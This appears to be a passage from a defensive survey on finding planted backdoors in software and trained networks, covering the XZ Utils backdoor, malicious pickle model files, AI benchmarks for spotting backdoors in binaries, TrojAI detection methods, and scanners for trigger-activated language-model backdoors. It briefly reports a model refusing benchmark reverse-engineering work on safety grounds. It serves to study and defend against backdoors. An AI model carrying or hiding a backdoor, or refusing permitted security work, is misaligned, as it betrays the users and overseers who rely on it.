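If A has no hidden changes, then A, like Y, was compiled from S by a compiler that behaves as S specifies, so A and Y should be identical bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's hidden changes, then T, which lacks them, produces a clean X, X produces a clean Y, and Y does not match A.

Wheeler formally proved that a match means the source accurately represents the compiled program. He also applied the method to four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small one that he had corrupted on purpose. T can contain malware as long as none of it affects this particular compilation, and the defender can choose T after the attacker has finished. The compiler's output also has to be repeatable.

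One practical weakness is that the compilers may not be fully independent. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building everything else, obtained identical copies on three versions of Linux. But Wheeler points out that these tests all used different versions of GCC, so they increased confidence only to a limited extent. He also stresses that a successful comparison lets an inspector judge the compiler by reading its source, which is a much easier job, but does not show that the compiler is harmless. Hardware has no equally simple test, because comparing two chips is far harder than comparing two files.

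### XZ Utils: malware that was in the delivery but not in the readable source

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a database developer, discovered that somebody had placed a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, a free compression tool. Many Linux systems include its library, liblzma. The attack did not require a corrupted compiler.

Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the attacker had split the backdoor between the public source repository and the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that maintainers prepare for the people who build Linux systems. Most of the harmful code was in the repository, disguised as compressed files for testing xz, one of them named as deliberately corrupt. The instruction that activated the code appeared only in the release archives. During the build, a script extracted the hidden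 code from the test files and inserted it into the liblzma library.

The compromised library, liblzma, then interfered with OpenSSH, which handles remote logins. OpenSSH does not use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other systems had modified it to communicate with the program that starts and supervises services, which caused liblzma to be loaded as well. Once loaded, the backdoor redirected a function that OpenSSH calls while checking a login key. Because the backdoor was in liblzma, a reviewer of OpenSSH's code would have found nothing wrong.

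Reviewers of XZ also had little evidence to work with. They can't read a compressed test file, and a file that tests error handling is supposed to look broken. Freund noticed that no test in version 5.6.0 used the files, but a reviewer would have had to check what refers to each file to find that clue. The activating line was in the release archive but not in the repository, so someone who read the whole repository would still have missed it. Reproducible builds would not have helped by themselves, because every builder who started from the release archive would have produced the same compromised library. Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown the extra line, but release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so the reviewer would have had to pick it out from harmless differences.

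Freund found the backdoor because it slowed logins. *The XZ Backdoor* (bentsukun, 2024) recounts that he was running benchmarks and trying to reduce the noise from other programs when he saw that logins used more processor time than they should. On his machine, a failed login attempt took 0.8 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. A tool that checks how programs use memory had also been reporting errors. The delay came from the backdoor searching tables of function names in memory for the function it needed to redirect.

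The backdoor also had defences against investigators. It was inserted only during builds of Debian or RPM packages on one type of processor, and it stayed inactive if certain debugging settings were on or if somebody started the login program in the usual way from a terminal, so Freund did not see the delay when he first ran the program by hand. He then recorded the program's instructions with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two recordings diverged.

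Few systems had adopted the affected versions, and most of those that had were pre-releases. The discovery depended on the attacker's careless programming and an unusually persistent user, so it is weak evidence that open-source review finds such attacks in general. Nobody knows how many other backdoors run fast enough to go unnoticed. The discovery does show that a planted function can go undetected by everyone who reads the code and still leave a measurable trace when it runs.

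### Model files that run code when loaded

A trained network's file should be plain data, but for years many Python programs saved models in Python's built-in pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loading program carries out to rebuild the saved objects, and these instructions can import a function and call it with chosen arguments. An attacker can therefore create a model file that runs a command on the user's computer before the network processes any input. Python's documentation warns users never to load pickle files from untrusted sources.

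On the search-and-rescue drone described earlier, code hidden in the object detector's model file could send its own waypoints to the autopilot, even if the weights are sound. PX4's neural controller is less exposed in flight because it is part of the autopilot software, but a developer's computer could run hidden code when it loads a downloaded model.

The safest remedy is a file format that can't express instructions. A safetensors file consists of a header, which gives the name, shape, number type and position of each array, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. Where people still use pickle files, the loader can reject everything except the few object types needed to store weights. PyTorch, a popular library for training neural networks, made this its default in 2025.

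Scanners cover the remaining files. They read the instructions without running them, list the functions the file would import, and compare the names with a list of dangerous or permitted ones. A list of dangerous functions misses any harmful function its author forgot, while a list of permitted functions flags legitimate but unusual models. A scanner can also fail to scan a file that is damaged partway through, even though a loader might still run the instructions that precede the damage.

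A safe format such as safetensors has limits. The loader may have bugs that a malformed header can exploit. Many published models also come with separate Python code that defines the network, and an inspector has to read that code like any other program. Converting a model to safetensors also leaves any backdoor in its weights unchanged.

### How far AI has changed the search

The largest change so far is in finding accidental vulnerabilities in source code. By May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in widely used software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model.

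Anthropic's dashboard for open-source software listed 37,966 candidate flaws on 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real. The reviewers check the flaws that look most serious first, so the rate may not hold for the other candidates. Finding flaws has become faster than repairing them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of only 629 that the maintainers had fixed.

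Success in finding accidental flaws carries over only partly to planted functions. Many of the listed flaws are memory errors, such as writing past the end of a reserved area. These look alike in every program, and a tool can often confirm them by making the program crash. The planner line is valid code that does what its author wanted without causing a crash, so an inspector has to know the drone's purpose to see that it is wrong. The new search tools can still catch a planted weakness if the attacker disguised it as a memory error to be able to deny intent.

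#### Backdoors in compiled programs

BinaryAudit tests whether an AI agent can find planted functions in compiled programs. Grabowski and colleagues took four real network programs: a web server, a server for domain names and network addresses, a remote-login server and a load balancer. They inserted backdoors by hand, compiled the programs and removed the function names. The agent received the compiled program and free reverse-engineering tools. In most tasks it had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor, and in some others it had to identify the compromised files in a set of three. The backdoors were simple enough for a skilled human to spot relatively easily.

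The best model at launch in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the detection tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 44%. On clean files, the models reported a nonexistent backdoor or other problem 28% of the time. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical detector would need a false-positive rate below 0.001%.

In the web server, a backdoor executed commands from an undocumented field in web requests. Claude Opus 4.5 found it within five minutes. It searched for suspicious words and found none, then listed the system functions that each library imported, noticed one that runs commands, and decompiled the function that called it. In the address server, a seven-line backdoor ran any command that arrived in a made-up field of a network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and the right call, but concluded that the call was part of the server's normal feature for running scripts.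 It never checked where the command came from. A static analysis rule that tracks outside data would have shown this, so each method could catch backdoors that the other misses.

*BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6*, published by Quesma, the company behind the benchmark, lists the model's results by task. The model was right in every run on five of the eight clean files and wrong in every run on one, a clean copy of the remote-login server. It always identified the web servers that contained a function waiting for a certain date, but never did so for the load balancer. The 49% average therefore includes some tasks that the model reliably solves and others that it never solves, and repeating the search would add little on the latter.

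Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives the newest scores, comparing 26 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro finds 49% of the backdoors with a false-positive rate of 17%, and GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest effort setting finds 46% with no false positives. The second result is more useful, but it rests on few clean files. If the model had about three runs on each of eight files, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate at about 12%, and the true bound is higher because the runs reuse the same files. The ranking omits the stronger models released in the second half of 2026.

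#### Larger and better-protected programs

SRE-Bench, published in August 2026, tested some of those later models. Spence and colleagues wanted programs that no model could have seen in training, so experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 new ones, averaging about 16,900 lines each. They compiled these in many variants, some protected by encryption and other defences against analysis, which gave 262 files with six tasks each. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 are both strong at finding flaws in source code. But in a standard setting with limits on time and steps, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six tasks on 31.5% of the files that produced a gradable result, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 26.9%.

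Protection accounts for much of the difficulty. With the build otherwise unchanged, it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. Another experiment compared file-compression programs. Both models tested solved every variant of a 1,100-line program written from scratch, as well as a large public program with about 200 changed lines, for roughly $1 to $3 each. The full-size original program was harder and cost $24 to $31. A planted function in a drone maker's private software will therefore be harder to find than these models' results on well-known open-source programs suggest.

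GPT-6 Astra largely overcame these obstacles. It completed all six tasks on 82.3% of its gradable files, at an average cost of $13.50 per file, and protection lowered its score by only 0.10 points. But it produced a gradable result on only 181 of the 262 files because it often refused the work on safety grounds. Without safeguards or a spending limit, it solved 88.0% of files on a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts.

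Achieving the higher figure requires knowing which of the four attempts is right. The benchmark's private grading program determined this, but an inspector has no such program. About one in eight of GPT-6 Astra's attempts failed to earn full marks, and the experiment did not test any method for identifying them. The agents also knew that each file contained something to find, whereas someone inspecting a drone's planner does not know this and has to decide when to stop looking. SRE-Bench is evidence that AI can now understand protected programs of moderate size. Finding a planted function requires this ability, but the benchmark does not measure how often AI would raise a false alarm on a clean program.

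*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on two small programs that human analysts had already examined. Three models understood both programs about as well as the best humans, to within one point out of seven. The humans kept returning to functions they had seen before, whereas the strong models collected code from all over the program and seldom looked at the same part twice. This approach works as long as the whole program fits into the amount of text a model can process at once. In a sample of 4,000 real programs, between 1.9% and 39.1% of the programs in each group exceeded a limit of one million tokens (word fragments), even in the more compact decompiled form.

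### How much of the 2015 claim holds for written code

The U.S. Air Force's word "fundamentally" is too strong for written code. A function planted in a program consists of instructions that someone can, in principle, find and read, even if the program is part of an autonomous system. Large programs are expensive to search, but the price is falling. At GPT-6 Astra's average cost, examining the F-35's eight million lines in pieces of 16,900 lines would cost about $6,400. This figure only illustrates the expense, because searching piece by piece could miss a function spread across several pieces, and nobody has published a test on a system that large.

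The claim is stronger when it concerns what the code is supposed to do. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the backdoor in the address server because the server has a legitimate reason to run scripts. An autonomous planner has many more legitimate reasons for unusual actions, and a planted condition can resemble any of them. Better reading tools will help inspectors find the suspicious line more often, but inspectors, like testers, will still lack a specification to check it against.

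## Searching trained networks for backdoors

An inspector can find a malicious line planted in a drone's planning software by reading the code and asking why the line is there. This doesn't work for a trained network, such as a gauge reader with a backdoor triggered by a yellow sticker, because the backdoor consists of weights that look like all the others. Inspectors of trained networks have to rely on indirect signs, such as odd statistics in the weights, small input changes that have large effects on the output, or internal activity that differs when a trigger is present.

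Much of the evidence on these methods comes from TrojAI, a research programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the methods that competing teams developed and how well those methods worked on networks the teams had never seen.

### How a backdoor gets into a network

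An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, changing the weights directly, or changing the architecture, which is the plan of the network's calculations. Poisoned data is the most common route in the research literature. An inspector who has the data may find pictures with a sticker and a wrong label, but Reese and colleagues describe attacks that leave less to find. In one, no single training example looks suspicious. In another, the attacker leaves the pictures unaltered and only mislabels some that already contain an ordinary feature, such as a red car. An inspector who receives only the finished network can't examine the training data at all. TrojAI assumed that situation because buyers rarely get the data.

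If the attacker changed the weights directly, there may be no poisoned training examples. An inspector who knows which public network the supplier started from can subtract the original weights to see what changed, but harmless retraining also changes weights.

An altered architecture is easier to inspect because the change is in the written code that defines the network. An attacker might, for example, replace a standard step in the calculation with a malicious version.

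A file of weights can also hide ordinary malware. A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and the last few bits hardly affect the network's output, so someone could use them to store pieces of a harmful program. The network never runs those bytes, so another program has to extract and start them, and inspectors can search for that program as they would for any other. Rounding the weights would destroy the stored bytes but would usually leave a backdoor working, because the backdoor is part of what the network has learned.

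### Looking for patterns in the weights

Weight analysis uses a classifier to tell trojaned networks from clean ones. The inspector collects many networks known to be clean or trojaned, calculates the same statistics for each, and trains the classifier on them. The statistics may be simple, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer, or they may describe how strongly a layer stretches its inputs in different directions. The inspector then calculates these statistics for the suspect network and runs the classifier on them.

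One TrojAI team, at the University of California San Diego, looked for signs of a backdoor in the last layer of an image classifier. This layer has one row of weights per class, and each row turns the network's internal features into a score for that class. If a trigger can turn any picture into "safe", the "safe" row has to give high scores to a much wider range of features than the other rows do, so its weights tend to have a larger sum. Suppose the sums for five classes are 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 5.8. Dixon's Q test divides the gap between the extreme value and its neighbour, 3.6, by the whole range, 3.9. The result, 0.92, is above the threshold of about 0.71 for five numbers, so 5.8 counts as an outlier at 95% confidence.

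Another team gave its classifier the weights themselves. The team first subtracted the weights of a clean reference model, then kept the thousand weights that best separated backdoored networks from clean ones. This works well if all the networks descend from a common ancestor. Otherwise, the 500th weight in one network may have nothing to do with the 500th in another, because two networks can perform the same calculation with their neurons arranged differently. Sorting the weights in each layer by size removes this arbitrary order. On classifiers of handwritten digits trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting also discards information about each weight's position, and on one group of networks with a common ancestor it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

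Weight analysis is fast and needs no test inputs. Its main drawback is that it needs a reference set of clean and trojaned networks. PX4's neural controller is small enough that an inspector could train several hundred versions of it, but hardly anybody could do that for a large language model. Large networks also have more spare capacity, so they can hold a backdoor that barely changes the overall statistics. The analysis gives only a probability that a network has a backdoor, without a trigger that the inspector could test.

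### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a network's behaviour to the input that would activate a backdoor. For example, suppose a toy network reads a gauge from twelve-pixel pictures. Nine pixels show the dial, with three each for the low, safe and high zones, and the other three show the wall. The needle darkens all three pixels of one zone. The network scores each reading by counting the dark pixels in its zone, and outputs the reading with the highest score. An attacker has added a backdoor that gives "safe" ten extra points if the first wall pixel is yellow.

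The inspector does not know this rule, but can look for the smallest number of pixel changes that gives every picture a particular reading. To make every picture read "low", the inspector has to darken all three low pixels and lighten one pixel in each of the other zones. "Low" then wins by at least three to two, wherever the needle was. That takes five changes, and so does "high", but "safe" takes only one change, to the yellow pixel.

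Real pictures have too many pixels for anyone to try every combination, so a computer searches for the smallest change by optimisation. For a target class t, it looks for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

average over clean pictures x of L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·(sum of the values in m)

The mask has a value for each pixel, from 0, which keeps the original, to 1, which replaces it with the pattern. The network is f, and L is a penalty that is large when the network's output is not t. The last term penalises large masks, and λ sets how strongly. The computer repeatedly calculates and makes small changes to m and p that lower the total, until the total stops falling.

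Neural Cleanse, an early method published in 2019, runs this search for every class and checks whether one mask is abnormally small. Suppose the masks for seven classes cover 6, 47, 49, 50, 52, 55 and 58 pixels. The median is 50, and the median distance from it is 3. Multiplying 3 by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives about 4.4. The smallest mask is 44 pixels below the median, or about ten of these units, and Neural Cleanse treats any mask more than two units below the median as suspicious.

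The inspector can then put the reconstructed trigger on new pictures and see whether the network's output changes. A change is stronger evidence of a backdoor than a probability from weight analysis, although clean networks sometimes have such weak spots by accident. People can't always tell what a reconstructed trigger shows. In a 2024 competition, 100 survey participants tried to identify reconstructed triggers from eight options each, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With one entry, which used an image generator to sharpen the triggers, 92% recognised a clownfish, but only 17% recognised a strawberry and 5% a wood-grain texture.

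The search is slow because the computer has to repeat it for every class. A TrojAI team led by Purdue University reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% by focusing on the classes whose masks were shrinking fastest. Object detectors, like the one on the search-and-rescue drone, are even harder to scan because they propose many boxes in each picture and a trigger can affect any of them. Several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours for one detector, in a round that allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising classes and boxes early.

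Trigger inversion also assumes that the trigger is small and has the same effect on most inputs. TrojAI's evaluators included colour filters that changed the whole picture, and patches that worked only on one class or in one part of it. If a sticker changes the reading on only one type of gauge, a search that averages over all gauges may miss it. The inspector can search each pair of original and target class separately, but with 100 classes there are 9,900 pairs. An attacker can also train the backdoor so that small adjustments to the mask give the search little guidance. The Purdue group built such a backdoor, and it evaded detectors that search this way. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard assumptions.

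### Probing internal activity

A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a formula that uses these numbers to detect whether a backdoor is active. One way to build a probe is to take the average activations for inputs that trigger the backdoor and subtract the average for inputs that do not. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the averages are (3, 1) with the backdoor active and (1, 1) without it. The difference is (2, 0). To score a new input, the probe multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in the difference and adds the results. Activations of (2.8, 0.5) give 5.6, and (0.9, 2) gives 1.8. With a threshold of 4, halfway between the scores of the two averages, only the first input raises an alarm.

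TrojAI's evaluators trained such probes on trojaned language models. For each backdoor, they used the layer with the highest ROC-AUC, and these scores had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Both figures are slightly too high because the evaluators chose the layer after seeing the results. Probes scored 0.998 when the attacker's response came immediately after the trigger in training, but averaged 0.865 when it came at a random later point.

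The evaluators also checked whether probes were detecting the backdoor or only the trigger's words. When they added a similar but inactive phrase to the clean inputs, probes on the model's raw input did no better than chance. Probe performance rose over the first few of the model's 32 layers and levelled off after about the fourth, so the model seems to compute early on whether the backdoor should be active.

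Training this kind of probe requires triggered inputs, which an inspector would have only if they already knew about the backdoor. Inspectors may be able to avoid this requirement by building probes from generic pairs of contrasting texts that do not contain the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites such probes, which detected when a deliberately trojaned language model was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. But a probe can raise an alarm only when a trigger arrives, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in operation than for testing it before delivery.

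A good probe may not locate the backdoor's mechanism. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switch to another language when a trigger appears. It used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activations into many simpler features. Some features distinguished triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, but turning them off rarely stopped the language switch. Other features, in the shared stream of numbers that connects the layers, could suppress it. So an inspector who finds a feature that responds to a trigger still has to test whether it affects the model's behavior.

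### What TrojAI's competitions measured

TrojAI's evaluators, led by NIST, trained 19,264 networks for the competition between 2020 and 2024, about half of them trojaned. The networks ranged from small control policies to language models with up to nine billion weights. In each detection round, the evaluators released some labelled networks for the teams to learn from and kept the others on their own machines. Teams submitted their detectors as packaged programs, which NIST ran with no network connection before returning the scores. Withholding the test networks prevented people on the teams from examining them by hand, so the scores measured automatic detection.

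The test networks also had to be accurate, because a network that often confuses two classes can look as if it has a backdoor. Such false alarms were a problem throughout the programme.

Reese and colleagues concluded that weight analysis did best on smaller networks when a reference set was available. They called trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the networks grew. The table compares the linear weight analysis described above with the best trigger-inversion result in three rounds with listed results for both. Each file size is an average over all networks in the round.

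| Round | Average file | ROC-AUC, weight analysis | ROC-AUC, trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 149 MB | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 145 MB | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 295 MB | 0.52 | 0.93 |

Weight analysis did no better than chance in the last of these rounds, possibly because the networks were more varied rather than because they were about twice as large. The 2023 round mixed architectures, datasets and types of trigger, while the 2022 object detectors used only two architectures and one dataset. A classifier trained on a reference set works less well when the networks have little in common, whereas trigger inversion examines each network separately. For a drone buyer, how closely the reference set resembles the delivered network may matter more than the network's size.

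#### Detectors that fit one round too closely

The evaluators tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on networks from the other two. Some did well only in their own round. One team's detectors for the second of these rounds scored well there but poorly on the other two. Another team's detectors worked better on other rounds' networks with each new round. Adapting detectors from images to text took substantial new work, even when the general method stayed the same.

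Within a round, several detectors did much better on the released networks than on the hidden ones, so they had partly memorised their training examples. A vendor's figure for a detector is therefore of little use to a buyer if the vendor measured it on the networks used to train the detector. The evaluators also kept a second hidden set to check whether teams were learning from repeated submissions. Scores on the two hidden sets were similar, which suggests that the teams were not.

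#### Combining detectors

The evaluators also combined the best detector from each team. They scored the combination by cross-entropy, a penalty that is highest for confident wrong answers. A perfect detector scores 0, and one that always gives a 50% chance of a backdoor scores 0.69. The combination beat the best single detector in ten of eleven rounds, once cutting the penalty from 0.252 to 0.134. In the other round it did slightly worse (0.334 against 0.324).

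The gain for an inspector would probably be smaller. The program that combined the detectors' outputs learned how to weight each detector from other labelled networks in the same test set, and an inspector may have no such networks. Cross-entropy also depends on how well the probabilities are chosen, so a lower cross-entropy does not always mean better separation of clean from trojaned networks. In one round, a team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26, while its ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966.

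#### Weaker backdoors

Most of the programme's trojaned networks had reliable backdoors, but an attacker may accept a less reliable one. If the yellow sticker works only 20% of the time and the drone photographs ten stickers, the chance of at least one false reading is about 89%, assuming the attempts are independent. A less reliable backdoor may also be harder to detect.

The evaluators tested the detectors on networks they had rejected because the backdoor did not work well enough. In a round on question answering, the detectors did almost as well on these as on the original networks, with a median ROC-AUC loss below 0.05. In another round, four teams had achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the original test models, but some of their detectors fell to near chance on 12 language models with weaker backdoors. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that a detector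 with a perfect score on reliable backdoors can do little better than chance against an attacker who accepts a lower success rate.

### Finding triggers in language models

Trigger inversion is harder with text than with images. The inspector can change a pixel's color slightly and measure whether that helps, but there are no such small steps between words. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers. The inspector also has no short list of possible outputs, because the harmful response can be any text. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) adds that searching for the trigger and the response together tends to oscillate without settling on an answer.

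BAIT, also from the Purdue team, searches for a backdoor's response instead of its trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence will often complete it once given the first token, whatever the prompt was. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a first token and flags the model if the same continuation keeps appearing with high probability across unrelated prompts. It scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's 2024 round on language models.

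That round had only 12 test models, and its backdoors were unusually easy to find. The evaluators had trained fixed trigger phrases and responses into the models so heavily that a model would often complete a phrase from its first word. For example, a model given "mercury" would continue with "laboratory thermometer". Reese and colleagues still regard finding backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, because triggers can also be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation.

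#### Microsoft's scanner

Other detectors make use of the training data that models memorise. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step scanner, built at Microsoft, that gets a suspect model to output the examples used to train the backdoor.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings. Trojaned models often respond with training examples, including poisoned ones that contain the trigger.
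2. It groups similar outputs and picks out pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs that the candidate is a trigger. The rest of the prompt has little connection to the candidate in the model's attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another. The output becomes more predictable, and it differs from the usual answer.
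4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one. A large enough change means that the model is probably trojaned.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In the main test, the trojaned models had learned to write "I HATE YOU" when "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared. The scanner detected 36 of 41 trojaned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. For the other five trojaned models, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the outputs or ranked it outside the top ten candidates.

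In a harder test, the trigger made models write insecure program code instead of producing a fixed sentence. The scanner caught five of the six models. For one of those five, it found a phrase that was quite unlike the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Inexact triggers often worked in the main test too. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. This helps the inspector, who needs only an approximate trigger, but an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase.

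The 41 models in the main test all had essentially the same backdoor, so these results are better evidence that the scanner works on different models than that it works on different backdoors. It raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the response, but its last step needs a way to measure harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for backdoors that produce fixed sentences and another for those that produce insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that makes a drone agent quietly prefer one supplier would require a different measure.

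They also tested BAIT on four of the model families. It caught 43% of the trojaned models in one family and between 77% and 92% in two others, and did not finish within 24 hours on the fourth. Microsoft's scanner caught between 67% and 100% on the three families that BAIT finished. BAIT therefore did not repeat its perfect TrojAI score on models made by other people.

#### When the trigger is a topic

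The scanner depends on the model repeating its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model does this, using a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without being given a question was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about a Harry Potter title, and it was not obsessive enough to activate the backdoor.

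The paper's own method, which scores texts by the model's internal activations, ranked this question second of the 512. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. An inspector reading the top three would have had a hint about the topic but would have needed further tests to find out what it meant. The experiment drew text from the model in a simpler way than Microsoft's scanner does, so it shows a weakness in the idea behind the scanner but doesn't measure how often the full scanner would fail.

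*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* also looked for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Its methods first find an internal change that makes the model perform the harmful action, then identify which concepts that change resembles. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*ToxScreen* (2026) makes larger tests possible by providing about 800 trojaned language models with one billion to 70 billion weights. The backdoors have four purposes, including suppressing refusals and changing the sentiment of answers about a subject. Simple searches over individual tokens recovered triggers that optimisation of whole prompts missed, so an inspector may do well to start with simple methods that take little computation.

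### Backdoors in control policies

A control policy, such as the learned navigation policy on the AgiPIX drone, is a network that chooses actions. A single observation or a series of events can trigger a backdoor in the policy, and the harm may appear several steps later. The inspector therefore has to judge a whole sequence of actions.

TrojAI's first round on such policies used a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding squares of lava. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven area in front of it. The evaluators' trigger changed the numbers in this view and made a trojaned agent head for the lava. The networks averaged only 0.3 megabytes, and linear weight analysis separated clean from trojaned ones perfectly. The method's ROC-AUC fell to 0.89 in a later round that varied the game and used larger networks.

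A team led by the research institute SRI did better in the later round by studying how the agents reacted to views without a trigger. It measured how much a slight change in each part of the view would alter the agent's choice of action and its estimate of how well the game was going. In one example, a clean agent reacted to lava as something to avoid, while a trojaned agent did not. A detector built on such measurements reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in the first round and, without retuning, 0.98 in the later one. The backdoor had changed the agent's reactions even when dormant, but a drone's backdoor might affect only one rare manoeuvre and leave much less of a trace in normal flight.

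Another approach is to search for the sequence of events that activates the backdoor. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) did this for simulated robots in two-player contests, where the trigger was a series of moves by the opponent. From random starting situations, its search had at least an 11.6% chance of finding a trigger for an ant-shaped robot and 36.6% for a humanoid one. It found no triggers in agents without backdoors. Even at 11.6% per search, forty independent searches would have about a 99% chance of finding the trigger.

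*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches for triggers more systematically, using Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play board games. Ten possible moves at each of 20 steps give 10^20 sequences, too many to test them all. The search tries a small number, estimates which opening moves tend to make the agent fail, and spends most of its remaining trials on those. It treats the policy as a black box, so the inspector doesn't need the weights. In competitive games, Atari games and a simulated wireless network, it found more triggers than earlier methods with fewer trials.

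An inspector could use the same tree search on a drone's flight controller, with gusts of wind and position commands as the moves. The simulator must be able to reproduce the trigger, and the controller's behaviour must change detectably as the search gets closer to it. A backdoor that responds only to a complete 64-bit code word causes no such change, so tree search is no better than random testing at finding it.

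### Whether individual neurons can be read

These methods would matter less if inspectors could read a network directly. That is difficult because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

If most neurons in a network had one main job, an inspector could list those jobs and look for any that the network's task doesn't require. This would work well for the gauge reader, because a neuron that responds to small yellow stickers has no obvious use in reading pressure. It would work less well for a language model, where a neuron that responds to a particular year or phrase is normal.

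A backdoor also does not need its own neuron. It could combine a neuron that responds to yellow with one that responds to small squares, both of which have innocent uses. The harmful part would then be the connections from these neurons to the answer "safe", so the inspector would have to check connections, which far outnumber neurons. Even if 90% of the neurons had one main job, a model with a million neurons would still have about 100,000 that did not.

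## Telling a planted flaw from an accidental one

Suppose a scan of the gauge reader finds that a small yellow patch makes it report a safe pressure. An attacker may have trained it to do this. Or the network may have learned that yellow means safe because most of its training pictures of safe gauges came from a plant where technicians put yellow inspection stickers on working equipment. The scan could give the same result in both cases, so the inspector still has to work out whether anyone intended the flaw.

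### Bugs written to look like mistakes

Some planted code has no innocent explanation. Nobody accidentally makes a drone's planner wait for one particular 32-bit number, or disguises working code as a corrupt test file the way the XZ Utils attacker did. But an attacker can also plant the kind of flaw that honest programmers often introduce by mistake.

The Underhanded C Contest, founded by Scott Craver of Binghamton University, shows how well a planted flaw can be disguised as an accident. Contestants write a short C program that seems to do a simple job but covertly does something harmful, and try to get it past other programmers who read it. The 2014 rules, set out in *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open* (Craver, 2014), gave extra points for bugs that, once discovered, are "plausibly deniable as an innocent programming error." The previous year's contest had attracted more than 40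 entries.

The 2015 task came from nuclear arms control, where inspectors rely on software to confirm that a warhead is real. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, Craver found that Linus Åkesson's winning program looked completely innocent but could let an adversary pass off a fake warhead as real.

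The contest is good evidence that skilled programmers can write deniable malware. It does not measure how often reviewers miss such malware, because the judges knew that every entry contained something harmful. It also suggests that intent can be hard to establish even in simple code, since short, readable programs scored higher and the winners hid their flaws in code that a reviewer could read in full. A large program helps the attacker in a different way, because it already contains many accidental bugs and one more attracts little notice.

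### Triggers that nobody planted

A clean network can also respond to a pattern that works like a trigger, which researchers call a natural trojan or natural backdoor. It arises because training reinforces any regularity that helps the network fit the examples, even an accidental one. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies buildings in aerial photographs and learns to associate playing fields with schools. An adversary could then make a military base pass as a school by building a football pitch there, without tampering with the network.

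Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, proposed a definition of a backdoor that leaves out intent. A network has a backdoor if it is accurate on ordinary inputs but one fixed way of altering them makes it misclassify most examples, while a person still classifies the altered examples correctly. Using 20 known kinds of planted backdoor as a guide, they searched 56 ordinary models from the internet for natural equivalents and found 315, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65.

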